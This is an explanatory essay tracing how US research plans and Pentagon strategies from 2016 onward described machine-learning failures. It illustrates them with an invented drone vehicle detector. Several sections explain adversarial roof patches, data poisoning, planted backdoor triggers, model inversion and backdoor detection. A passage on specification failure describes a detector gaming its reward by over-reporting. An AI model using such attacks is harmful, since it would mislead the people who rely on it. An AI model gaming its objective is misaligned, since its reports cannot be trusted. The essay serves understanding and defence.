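# How defence and national AI strategies described the failures of machine learning, 2016–2024

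## What failures of machine learning did governments have to describe?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives the rules of a task from examples, instead of engineers writing them by hand as in older methods. Most of what governments have meant by artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s is based on it. Between 2016 and 2024 the United States, the European Union, Britain, NATO and China published strategies, principles and directives on AI, and in many of them they promised systems that would be "robust", "reliable" or "secure".

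In engineering, reliability and robustness have separate meanings. Reliability is how consistently a system performs a defined task under stated conditions. Robustness is how well it keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings differ from those of its training and testing, whether the difference is natural or caused by an attacker. A detector can be very reliable over the fields where its makers tested it but fail in the next valley. A promise of robust AI can refer to several distinct failures, and a remedy for one often does not help with the others.

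### How much force each kind of document has

A strategy sets out what a government intends to do and which bodies should do it. It guides budgets and later orders but is not legally binding. Principles commit an institution to general norms and leave any tests or thresholds to later instructions. A directive is an order within a department that officials must follow, though it seldom gives outsiders any rights. In the United States, the annual National Defense Authorization Act is a statute through which Congress can create offices, demand reports and impose duties on the Pentagon. Separate appropriations acts provide most of the money.

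Technical standards and guidelines describe how to build or measure something, and by themselves they are voluntary. They include the fullest official account of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, issued a version in January 2024 and the final edition in March 2025. The final edition states that its guidance has no force of law (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

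A standard becomes more binding when a statute or contract refers to it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works under the European Union's AI Act. The Act uses broad terms, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to turn them into "harmonised standards". A system that meets those standards is then presumed to meet the Act's related requirements, unless someone shows otherwise. A numerical requirement in a standard can therefore matter more to a manufacturer than the descriptive language in a strategy.

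### How a classifier learns from examples

A single invented example, with made-up numbers, illustrates each failure below. An army wants a program that finds vehicles in drone photographs. Its engineers cut pictures of temperate farmland in summer into 50,000 small tiles, and people label each tile "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The program is a classifier, meaning that it sorts inputs into categories. In the notation used here, x is a tile, y is its correct label and f is the classifier, so f(x) is the classifier's answer.

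Inside f are millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. A loss function ℓ scores each answer, in the simplest version 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. (Engineers train with smoother versions, which show in which direction to adjust.) Training changes the parameters a little at a time so as to lower the average loss over the n training tiles:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low score on those tiles proves little, because the parameters may simply have stored them. So the engineers hold back 10,000 tiles and test on these. The detector classifies 96% of them correctly, and it finds 96% of the vehicles among them. The test estimates the average error over everything that the same drones, season and countryside would produce. That population, with the frequency of each kind of tile in it, is the training distribution P:

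Err(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

E stands for the average, and here the error is about 0.04. The estimate is valid only for P. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that almost all machine-learning algorithms rely on the assumption that a model's inputs will come from the same distribution as its training data.

### Distribution shift

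The army sends its drones to a desert in winter. The light is lower, the shadows are longer and dust covers the roofs. Nobody has interfered with anything, yet the detector now finds only 74% of the vehicles. The classifier f is the same and the formula is the same; only the distribution has changed, from P to Q:

Err(f; Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

This is distribution shift, a natural difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. The held-out test could not have revealed it, because the held-out tiles also came from P. Accuracy on clean test data is generally a poor guide to accuracy on altered data, a finding that *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits to a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich.

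The program may also fail without warning. Papernot explains that a standard classifier has to choose among the categories it was trained on, even for an input that belongs to none of them. In his example, a medical risk model with the categories cancer, diabetes and low risk must pick one of the three for a patient who is only nearsighted. A military test had the same problem. In December 2021 the magazine Defense One reported, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, on an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change in the sensor data. The program was right about 25% of the time, while its own confidence was about 90%. For an operator, this is arguably worse than a program that accurately reports a low score.

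The usual remedies are plain ones: collect data from the new conditions, retrain, watch performance in use, and forbid use where nobody has tested.

### Adversarial examples

Now an opponent paints a pattern on the roofs of its trucks. The engineers' 96% still stands for ordinary trucks, and the desert figure is still 74%, but the detector finds only 8% of the trucks with the pattern. The pattern turns each picture into an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Using one is an evasion attack. In the textbook version the attacker adds a change δ to the input, and the size of δ may not exceed a limit ε:

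AdvErr(f; P) = E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is taken for each tile before averaging, because the attacker may pick the most damaging change that the limit allows for every tile, whereas the effects of weather are not chosen. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. The two can differ greatly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an adversary can often reduce a system with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

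The number can't be interpreted without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box attacks using recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For a pattern on a painted roof, a limit on area replaces the limit ε, and the pattern must also work after printing, at a distance and in changing light.

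*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes an attack on a close real counterpart of the invented detector, a program that finds cars from above. Woo and Lee attacked it with full knowledge of its workings and scored it by mean average precision, which combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct.

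| Test images (all digital) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56.22% |
| Simulated snow, rain, fog and similar effects | 34.15% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 20.01% |
| Optimised pattern on the roof | 5.98% |

Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised design, but their scores leave room for doubt because a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Optimisation makes more difference on their other measure, the detector's confidence that a car is present, which fell by 73% with the optimised design and 29% with a random pattern. They then printed roof patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and filmed real cars from roughly 40 and 60 metres up. Confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the scene, the light and the car's motion. The earlier *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) also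 found that lighting, weather, season and distance affect such attacks, so natural conditions that make a detector less reliable can also make an attack on it less effective.

Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing which changes would fool the detector.

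Three kinds of defence have lasted. Adversarial training generates attacks during training and adds them, correctly labelled, to the examples, so that the parameters minimise AdvErr instead of Err. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee within a certain distance of the input. Formal verification proves properties of the network, but it needs so much computation that it has been limited to smaller networks. Vassilev and colleagues find that all three reduce accuracy in exchange for robustness and need extra computation, and they describe designing models that are both accurate and resistant as an open problem.

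The public leaderboard RobustBench gives an idea of how much accuracy models lose under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that it tests each model with a fixed set of four attacks and lists 98 models for one widely used task. In this task, models sort tiny photographs into ten categories while an attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 steps in 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces some entries from March 2026. One model classifies 88.74% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 66.10% under attack, and another classifies 93.69% and 63.89%. These results are strong for the field, but the task is a toy problem and a person would hardly notice the changes to the photographs.

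Many other defences failed completely. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and later all thirteen of another set, by designing each attack around the defence. The same paper finds that the protection from adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another, and that the guarantees of smoothing usually cover only changes too small for the eye to detect. *Position* (2025) argues that attack research on language models is making no progress, and that progress is slow even on small changes to images.

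### Poor data, data poisoning and backdoors

Suppose that the people who labelled the tiles were tired and marked haystacks as vehicles, or that the collection contains hardly any white trucks. This is a problem of data quality: how accurate, complete and representative data are when nobody is tampering with them. In data poisoning somebody is. An attacker replaces the training set D with an altered set D′, and the ordinary training procedure does the rest:

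f′ = the classifier that minimises the average loss over D′

The training procedure works correctly and fits the poisoned data D′ as faithfully as it would have fitted the original data D. In the cruder form of poisoning, an attacker degrades the whole model. For example, a hostile contractor flips a tenth of the labels, and the detector's accuracy drops from 96% to 81%. Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches this because the damage is broad. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs is much harder to notice.

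A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The contractor slips in 300 tiles of vehicles with an orange square on the roof, labelled "no vehicle". Write t for the trigger and c for the answer that the attacker wants:

f′(x) = y for nearly all ordinary x, but f′(x + t) = c

The detector still scores 96% on the held-out tiles but finds only 1% of the vehicles marked with an orange square. The square works only because someone tampered with the training data beforehand, unlike the painted pattern in the evasion attack, which exploited a weakness already present in a model trained on untampered data. The attacker therefore usually needs access to the training data and, later, to the scene.

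Poisoning has happened outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, and mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In both cases the developers kept updating the model with data from the public.

The best evidence on defences against backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of inspecting a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches backwards for an input pattern that would set off hidden behaviour. It needs far more computation but arguably did best in the programme's contests. Detection methods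 for images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Removing a known backdoor without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues also found weaknesses that work like backdoors but that nobody had planted, which bears on a continuing argument over whether attacks and natural errors share a cause.

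### Model inversion

An attack may leave every answer correct. Model inversion recovers information about the training data from a trained model. In a simple form the attacker searches for the input that the model matches most confidently to some category c:

x̂ = the x that maximises the model's confidence in c

If the invented detector had a category for each type of vehicle, and one type were a secret prototype that the army had photographed for training, an outsider who obtained the model could produce a rough likeness of the prototype without changing the detector's 96% score. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method produces images resembling those in the training set but does not recover the originals. They treat it as one of several privacy attacks; another is to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

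The most rigorous protection against this wider group is differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record can affect the result by more than a set amount. The noise reduces accuracy, and organisations often choose settings that give weak protection. Other defences against inversion have been tested leniently. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the designers of one defence varied the attacker's loss function and step size separately, and missed a vulnerability that appeared when both were changed together.

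### Specification failure

In the last version of the story the data are good, the climate is familiar and there is no enemy. The engineers have built a detector that adjusts itself to earn a reward, and they have set the reward as the number of detections. Over a valley that holds 40 vehicles it reports 310. By its stated objective this is an excellent result. Write R for the reward that the engineers wrote down and U for what the army wants:

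f* = the f that maximises R(f), while U(f*) is far below the best attainable U

This is specification failure, in which the system does what its stated objective rewards, but that is not what its makers wanted. More data would not help, since R would still favour false reports, and better optimisation would make the problem worse.

The detector passes verification, which compares a system with its written specification, but fails validation, which checks whether the system meets the user's real need. A photograph of the valley is enough to show the failure. Roth and colleagues draw a related distinction between requirements, which concern the world, and specifications, the measurable substitutes that engineers can build to. Fairness and robustness are requirements that nobody can observe directly, so someone has to choose data sets and metrics to represent them, and each choice leaves something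 out.

The paper itself examines a related problem, in which a system improves on an added metric at the expense of its main task or other requirements. Of 74 research papers that measured an additional property of this kind, 62 also tried to improve the score, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use it. The finding matters for official language because, once a standards body turns "robust" into a score, a manufacturer can raise the score without making the product more robust in any sense the legislator intended.

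### Telling the failures apart

An officer who sees only that the detector missed a truck cannot tell whether the cause was dust, paint or a trigger planted two years earlier. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says more generally that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model is receiving new but real data or is under attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that recognising adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so automatic detection offers limited help.

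Even the definition of an attack is unclear. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) ask whether a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera is attacking it. They also write that a programmer can often patch a bug in ordinary software with a few lines of code, while repairing a model may require retraining it at considerable expense, and the new model may do worse on ordinary inputs.

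Assurance, the evidence for trusting a system to behave as required, therefore has to come from several different tests. One of them is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The table includes failures both with and without an adversary.

| Failure | Adversary? | Stage at which it enters | Test that reveals it | Main remedy |
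|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | No | Use, when conditions change | Trials on data from the new conditions | New data, retraining, monitoring, limits on use |
| Adversarial example | Yes | Use, through the input | Red teaming with attacks designed around the defence | Adversarial training, smoothing, a second kind of sensor; none complete |
| Poor data quality | No | Data collection and labelling | Audit of labels and coverage | Correct and extend the data |
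| Data poisoning | Yes | Training data | Performance monitoring for broad damage; checks on the origin of data for narrow damage | Control of sources, filtering, robust training methods |
| Backdoor | Yes | Training data, or a model from a supplier | Trigger inversion, weight analysis; ordinary accuracy tests miss it | Trusted suppliers, retraining; certain removal unsolved |
| Model inversion | Yes | After training, through access to the model | Attempted reconstruction of training data | Differential privacy, limits on access |
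| Specification failure | No | Choice of loss, reward or metric | Validation against the user's real need | Rewrite the objective; use several measures and human review |

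## How did the White House research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 describe them?

The White House has published three national plans for AI research, in October 2016, June 2019 and May 2023. All three came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and each contains a "Strategy 4" titled "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems". Because the publisher, purpose and heading stayed the same, the plans are unusually easy to compare, and changes in their wording were probably deliberate, though some may have been oversights.

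The plans guide research funding only loosely. The earliest, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion for 2015. In the covering letter, the council left agencies free to follow their own priorities, as long as they coordinated and the overall portfolio fitted the plan.

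### Four challenges from a Pentagon briefing

Strategy 4 of the 2016 plan begins by asking for assurance that a system will operate safely and securely before it comes into wide use. It then lists four challenges:

- "Complex and uncertain environments": a system has more possible states than anyone can test, and it may meet conditions that its designers never considered.
- "Emergent behavior": a system that goes on learning after deployment may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict.
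- "Goal misspecification": human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goals in the program may differ from the ones the programmer had in mind.
- "Human-machine interactions": people respond to a system in different ways, and the variation may affect its safety.

A footnote credits the list to "DoD Autonomy Roadmap", a presentation that J. Bornstein gave at a defence industry conference in March 2015. Autonomy in the military sense concerns machines that act without an operator's direct control, which largely explains why most of the list would apply equally to a robot whose rules engineers had written by hand. Only emergent behaviour depends on learning. Distribution shift fits under complex environments, but the drafters described a gap in design and testing and did not mention training data. Engineers can fix a hand-programmed vehicle by writing a rule for the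 case they overlooked, but to fix a trained classifier they need examples from the new conditions.

None of the four challenges involves an adversary. Goal misspecification is the same thing as specification failure, and the plan's one-sentence definition of it is accurate.

A companion report of the same week, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), comes closer to describing distribution shift. It identifies a major challenge in moving AI from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where "unpredictable things can happen", and it recommends learning from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. It also treats fairness and safety as related technical problems, since in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that justifies confidence. The comparison has some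 merit, because a vehicle detector trained on very few images of white trucks has the same gap in its data as a face-recognition system trained on very few images of dark-skinned faces.

To address the four challenges "and others", the 2016 plan calls for investment in explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and long-term safety. A footnote to this passage cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues had published months earlier, and three other works. Amodei and colleagues used separate names for several failures, including "distributional shift" and "reward hacking", but neither phrase appears in Strategy 4. The footnote shows that the drafters knew the paper, but it is weak evidence that the paper shaped their text.

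The five research areas do not match the four challenges. Unforeseen conditions appear again under verification and validation, where the drafters proposed systems that assess, diagnose and repair themselves. They defined verification and validation in the usual way, but did not point out that a system with a misspecified goal can pass verification and still fail validation.

They also gave "reliable" an odd meaning, listing it among the qualities of trusted systems and defining a reliable system as one that "acts as the user intended". In ordinary engineering usage, a system with a bad objective can be highly reliable if it does the same unwanted thing every time.

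### Poisoned data and altered objects as "cyber attacks"

The passage on security opens by stating that AI in critical systems must be "robust in order to handle accidents" and should also be secure against "intentional cyber attacks". Robustness here means handling accidents, whereas machine-learning researchers often use the word for resistance to attack.

The plan then introduces "adversarial machine learning", still in quotation marks, as a field that studies how far an AI system can be compromised. The methods it lists are "contaminating" the training data, modifying algorithms, and making "subtle changes to an object" so that the system fails to identify it, as with prosthetics that fool face recognition. Contaminating the data is data poisoning, and the altered object is an adversarial example. Modifying algorithms could mean either planting a backdoor or an ordinary break-in by someone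 who rewrites the program. The list does not include model inversion.

"Cyber attack" suits the modified algorithm, since the attacker has to get at the software, but it fits the prosthetics poorly. A person wearing them in front of a camera has not entered a network, and no password or software patch would stop them. The label was still useful because it placed an unfamiliar subject in an established field with its own federal research plan, to which the AI plan referred readers for more detail. The AI plan also said that some of the risks were specific to AI.

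The passage ends with the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which programs analysed and countered cyber attacks on their own. The contest used AI for security, which has little bearing on protecting a detector from a pattern on a roof.

### Value alignment as a problem for later

The last passage of Strategy 4 concerns systems that may "eventually" rewrite their own software, which it calls "recursive self-improvement". It calls for research on monitors that compare a system's behaviour with its designers' original goals, and on ways to confine a system during evaluation. It also calls for research on "value learning", in which a system infers what its users want, and on values that provably survive self-modification.

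The 2016 plan deals with goals twice, as a present difficulty in programming and as a distant problem of self-modifying machines. Nearly all the research it requests in Strategy 4 on getting goals right concerns the distant problem. The official forecast may explain this. In the letter that opened the companion report, the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith judged it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. But specification failure does not require broad intelligence and can occur in a simple detector with a badly chosen reward.

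### 2019: a new opening above the old text

In September 2018 the Trump administration asked the public how to revise the plan and received nearly 50 responses. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, wrote that nobody had asked to remove any strategy. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, respondents wanted more attention to making AI trustworthy.

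The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) adds a new opening of about a page and a half, then repeats the 2016 text almost word for word, including the four challenges, the credit to Bornstein, the footnote citing *Concrete Problems*, the paragraph on cyber attacks and the passage on value alignment. The editors also corrected a garbled author's name in a footnote and removed a box about NASA software.

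The new opening has the clearest sentence on attacks in any of the three editions. It says that by 2019 it was clearer how someone could make a system "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", through adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion respectively. These are the researchers' own terms, and model inversion, an attack on privacy, was not in the 2016 plan.

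The three verbs cover much more than the three attacks. A detector moved from summer farmland to a winter desert also does the wrong thing, and one trained on haystacks that tired people labelled as vehicles has learned the wrong thing, though neither case involves an enemy. The drafters offered the attacks only as examples, but they gave no others and went on to call the whole group "AI safety and security problems". A reader new to the subject could easily conclude that machine learning fails mainly because of attacks.

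The next sentence is frank for a government strategy in stating that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive". This was still true six years later, when NIST published its final taxonomy of attacks.

The plan called for research that "systematically explores the space of adversaries", and for algorithms with "provable robustness guarantees against classes of adversaries". This wording is more exact than anything in the 2016 plan. The reference to classes of adversaries implies that a guarantee depends on a threat model and does not hold against an attacker with capabilities outside it.

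The request also gave "robust" a second meaning in the 2019 plan. On page 24, the word means resistant to an adversary. On page 26, in the paragraph carried over from 2016, it means able to cope with accidents, and resisting attackers is treated separately as security. The plan does not reconcile the two meanings, so an agency official could have cited either page to justify funding "robust AI".

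The treatment of specifications changed in a similar way. The new opening calls for testing and formal verification to establish that a system meets its specifications, which it describes as doing "exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". If the objective is wrong, a system can meet its specifications without doing what it is supposed to do. The old definitions of verification and validation, one page later, distinguish between the two.

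The later edition added a warning that a larger system inherits the weaknesses of any AI component connected to it. The drafters were also wary of the phrase "safety by design", because it might suggest that safety concerns only designers, whereas they thought it mattered throughout a system's life. A sidebar listed new research programmes, and all those on AI security dealt with attacks.

### 2023: what the rewrite kept, cut and added

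The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* says it includes relevant text from the earlier plans, but very little of that text remains in Strategy 4. The strategy shrank from four pages to two and is organized under the headings "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI".

The revised plan kept the principle that safety and security should be considered at every stage of a system's life. It also kept model inversion, adversarial attacks and formal verification as research topics, and one sentence on safe interaction between people and machines. It no longer listed the four challenges, and it dropped the definitions of verification and validation and the odd definition of "reliable". It also omitted the sentence about doing, learning and revealing the wrong thing, the admission that solutions were elusive,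 and the request for provable guarantees against classes of adversaries.

The most serious loss in the 2023 update is the warning that a system might meet conditions its designers had not considered. Both earlier editions gave this warning in the first challenge and again under verification and validation. The 2023 version of Strategy 4 omits it and does not describe distribution shift, which is probably the most common way for a trained model to fail in use. Public demand seems unlikely to explain the omission. In the update's introduction, the Executive Office of the President reported more than 60 responses, many of which had endorsed the analysis and organisation of the earlier plans.

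The 2019 plan used an argument about the whole life of a system as a reason to distrust the phrase "Safety by Design". The 2023 plan restated that argument but concluded that "Safety by Design" must "therefore" be an important part of federal research.

Neither earlier edition defined safety or security. The 2023 update borrows definitions from a workshop report on trustworthy AI. Under these, safety means guarding against new harm that a system might cause, while security means "monitoring a system's integrity". Defining the terms was worthwhile, but the definition of security is too narrow for the text that follows. It excludes model inversion, which Strategy 4 twice lists as a security problem, because model inversion breaches confidentiality without affecting the system's integrity.

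The 2023 plan's definition of data poisoning is worse, covering any case in which "AI training or input data are manipulated". Input data are what a finished model receives in use, so the definition also includes many evasion attacks. The plan lists "manipulating objects in the physical world" separately, among other forms of attack. An opponent who hides a truck from detection by altering the digital photograph is therefore poisoning data, but one who paints the same pattern on the truck's roof is not. Both attacks exploit the same weakness in a model that has not been tampered with. Slipping false labels into the training set, which the definition groups with altering the photograph, requires different access and calls for different defences. The 2019 plan had used separate, ordinary terms for these two kinds of attack.

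The 2023 plan discusses goals again, but in different places. It lists "specification gaming", in which a system learns to "achieve numerical requirements but somehow avoids accomplishing the desired task", among the long-term risks, near the existential risk from artificial general intelligence. "Goal alignment" appears under security, in a list of open questions about metrics. The description of specification gaming is good, but the plan classes it as a long-term risk, whereas Bornstein's list had treated it as a current problem.

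Other additions made the plan more practical. It recommended red teaming, in which trusted partners play the attacker. It warned that most developers rely on the same few software tools, through which someone could compromise many systems. It also raised, but did not answer, what it called a fundamental question: how much testing is enough before releasing a system whose behaviour varies or is hard to explain.

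In Strategy 1, on long-term research, the Executive Office of the President noted that large language models such as GPT-4 tend to "hallucinate", and asked for work on their validity, reliability, security and resilience, "especially in response to adversarial attacks". That emphasis fits poorly with hallucination, which can occur without an attack.

Strategy 4 of the 2023 update uses the word "robust" twice, once to describe AI written with better programming languages and once to describe a set of tools. It does not define the word in either place.

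The table compares the wording of Strategy 4 in the three editions. For data quality the wording comes from Strategy 5, on shared datasets.

| Failure or property | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Conditions "never considered" during design | Same text | No description |
| Adversarial example | "subtle changes to an object" | Adds "adversarial examples" and "evasion attacks" | Manipulated "input data"; changes that people cannot perceive; altered physical objects |
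| Data poisoning | "contaminating" training data | Adds "data poisoning" | "data poisoning", widened to include input data |
| Backdoor | No term | Only in the name of a research programme | No term; a warning about compromised tools |
| Model inversion | Absent | "model inversion" | "model inversion" |
| Data quality (Strategy 5) | "inconsistent, incomplete, and noisy data" | "high-quality datasets" | "sufficiently representative" datasets |
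| Specification failure | "goal misspecification"; "value-alignment" | Same text | "specification gaming"; "goal alignment" |
| Robustness | Coping with accidents | Coping with accidents; resisting adversaries | No stated meaning |
| Reliability | Acting "as the user intended" | Same text | No stated meaning |
| Verification and validation | Separate definitions | Same text, blurred by the new opening | Named as stages, without definitions |
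| Red teaming | Absent | Absent | Trusted partners who act as adversaries |

### The AI Action Plan and the next research plan

In July 2025, the second Trump White House returned to the subject with *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of actions for federal agencies. One of its headings is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability means understanding why a model produces its answers, and control usually means keeping a model within limits that people have set. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the plan included this heading because unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work.

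The Action Plan proposes a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and "adversarial robustness", which means resistance to attack. It drops the word "adversarial" when it sets a priority for the next national research plan, which the American Institute of Physics quotes as "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. An agency could meet that priority by working on attacks, on unfamiliar conditions such as deserts, or on both, much as it could have under the 2019 plan.

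In July 2025 that next plan was "forthcoming", but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of it. The closest document is the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, which names AI and autonomy as a priority and guides federal research that supports national security. Congress required it separately, and it does not replace the AI research plan. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported on 20 August that the White House science office was still due to produce an AI plan. The office's White House news page lists no such plan among its releases from late May to the end of October.

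Slow progress on this item would not be unusual. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the Action Plan's 103 recommendations in late August and found a completed public result for seven, partial implementation of 54 and work in progress on nine. It could not verify any progress on the other 33 from public sources. The 2023 update, written under an administration that left office in January 2025, is still the latest edition of the national research plan, so its definition of data poisoning is also the latest in the series.

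## How did the Pentagon's strategies and principles describe them?

The Pentagon released its first AI strategy in February 2019, between the first and second White House research plans. By then, two groups of outside experts had advised it on how machine learning systems fail, and their advice was more precise than the strategy on several points.

### What the scientific advisers had told the department

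The earlier advice is in the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, wrote that a company can rearrange a warehouse to suit its robots, but an army has to operate in whatever surroundings it meets. Companies also rarely face an intelligent opponent who is trying to defeat their machines. Many military systems would therefore have to be "robust enough to cope with" deception, assault and countermeasures.

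In that passage, "robustness" means withstanding an enemy. The board discussed natural differences in conditions elsewhere, as a matter of self-awareness. It wanted a machine to detect when it was working outside its "original design boundaries or assumptions". The vehicle detector trained on summer farmland would need this ability in the desert, but an ordinary classifier doesn't have it.

The board also warned that an enemy could "mis-train" a system that keeps learning in use by showing it misleading circumstances, a form of data poisoning that requires no break-in. For example, an enemy could drive empty trucks past drones every day for a month, until the detector learned to ignore them. The board put this warning in its discussion of cyber security, where it ranked the theft of secrets below corruption and loss of service. That discussion did not cover model inversion, a form of theft.

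The board judged the department's testing methods inadequate for software that learns, because such software changes with experience and may have no single correct answer to check against. It recommended testing throughout a system's life and red teaming at every stage, and it suggested starting with logistics, where success is easy to measure. It was too optimistic about data. It described learning algorithms as "expert at finding that data which is useful, and ignoring the irrelevant", but an algorithm trained on haystacks labelled "vehicle" will learn from those mislabelled examples too.

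JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, dealt with machine learning more directly. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked it about systems with "very limited robustness" in open and uncertain surroundings. Here "robustness" referred to unfamiliar conditions, of which unfriendly agents were only one part. The department had therefore used "robust" in two senses in its own papers before it wrote a strategy.

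The office hoped that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to do any intellectual task a person can, would be the remedy. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) recommended spending only modestly on that, and more on turning deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, into a proper branch of engineering. Deep learning was weak on what JASON called the "ilities", among them reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability". JASON explained that a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, so nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on rare cases.

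JASON cited a well-known experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person, the network classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON concluded that in such a large space "there will always be pockets which are misclassified", and that the Pentagon probably could not tolerate such mistakes.

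The conclusion is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the attacker. The researchers had used the network itself to work out a pattern that would make it mistake a panda for a gibbon. Anyone with access to the network can produce this error at will, but a tester who treated it as an unlucky mistake might try thousands of ordinary panda photographs and never see it.

JASON dealt better with failures that no adversary caused. It warned that training data might not represent the real world, and that some errors are much worse than others. It concluded that the department's requirements should address error rates, and that testers should "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior" instead of only checking that a system meets its requirements.

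### The 2018 strategy and its four undefined words

The Department of Defense dated its AI strategy 2018 but launched it on 12 February 2019, according to the department's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). The 17-page public summary mostly argues for adopting AI quickly. It also promises investment in AI that is "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure". The summary uses these four words together twice, the second time in a heading, and defines none of them.

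The first sentence under the heading also departs from the list, giving the aim as systems that are "safe, secure, and robust". It replaces "reliable" with "safe", with no sign of an intended difference in meaning. The rest of the sentence, which contains nearly all the technical content, promises research into systems with fewer accidents, more resilience to "hacking and adversarial spoofing", less unexpected behaviour and less bias.

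| Phrase in the strategy | Closest technical failure | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| "lower risk of accidents" | Distribution shift, poor data quality or specification failure | Weak: an accident is a result, and any of these can cause it |
| "hacking" | Data poisoning or a backdoor, if the intruder reaches the training data or the model | Partial: it covers any break-in to a computer |
| "adversarial spoofing" | Adversarial example | Fairly good, but it also covers false radar and GPS signals |
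| "less unexpected behavior" | None in particular | No clear match: almost every failure can surprise its users |
| "minimize bias" | Poor data quality | Partial: a badly chosen objective can also produce bias |

"Spoofing" is an older military word for sending false signals. The Defense Science Board had used it for attacks on GPS and sensors, and a false signal can fool a GPS receiver that contains no machine learning. But a painted roof that hides a truck from a detector is also a kind of spoofing, so the word is the closest the strategy comes to describing an evasion attack.

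"Unexpected behavior" is the least useful phrase because it covers successes as well as failures. The board had pointed out that software may find unexpected patterns that lead to better answers. A supply program that chooses a strange but cheaper route surprises its users, and so does the detector that over-reports to earn its reward. Only the detector has failed, and someone has to compare its objective with what the army wanted to see why. The strategy has no term for that comparison, and it doesn't mention model inversion.

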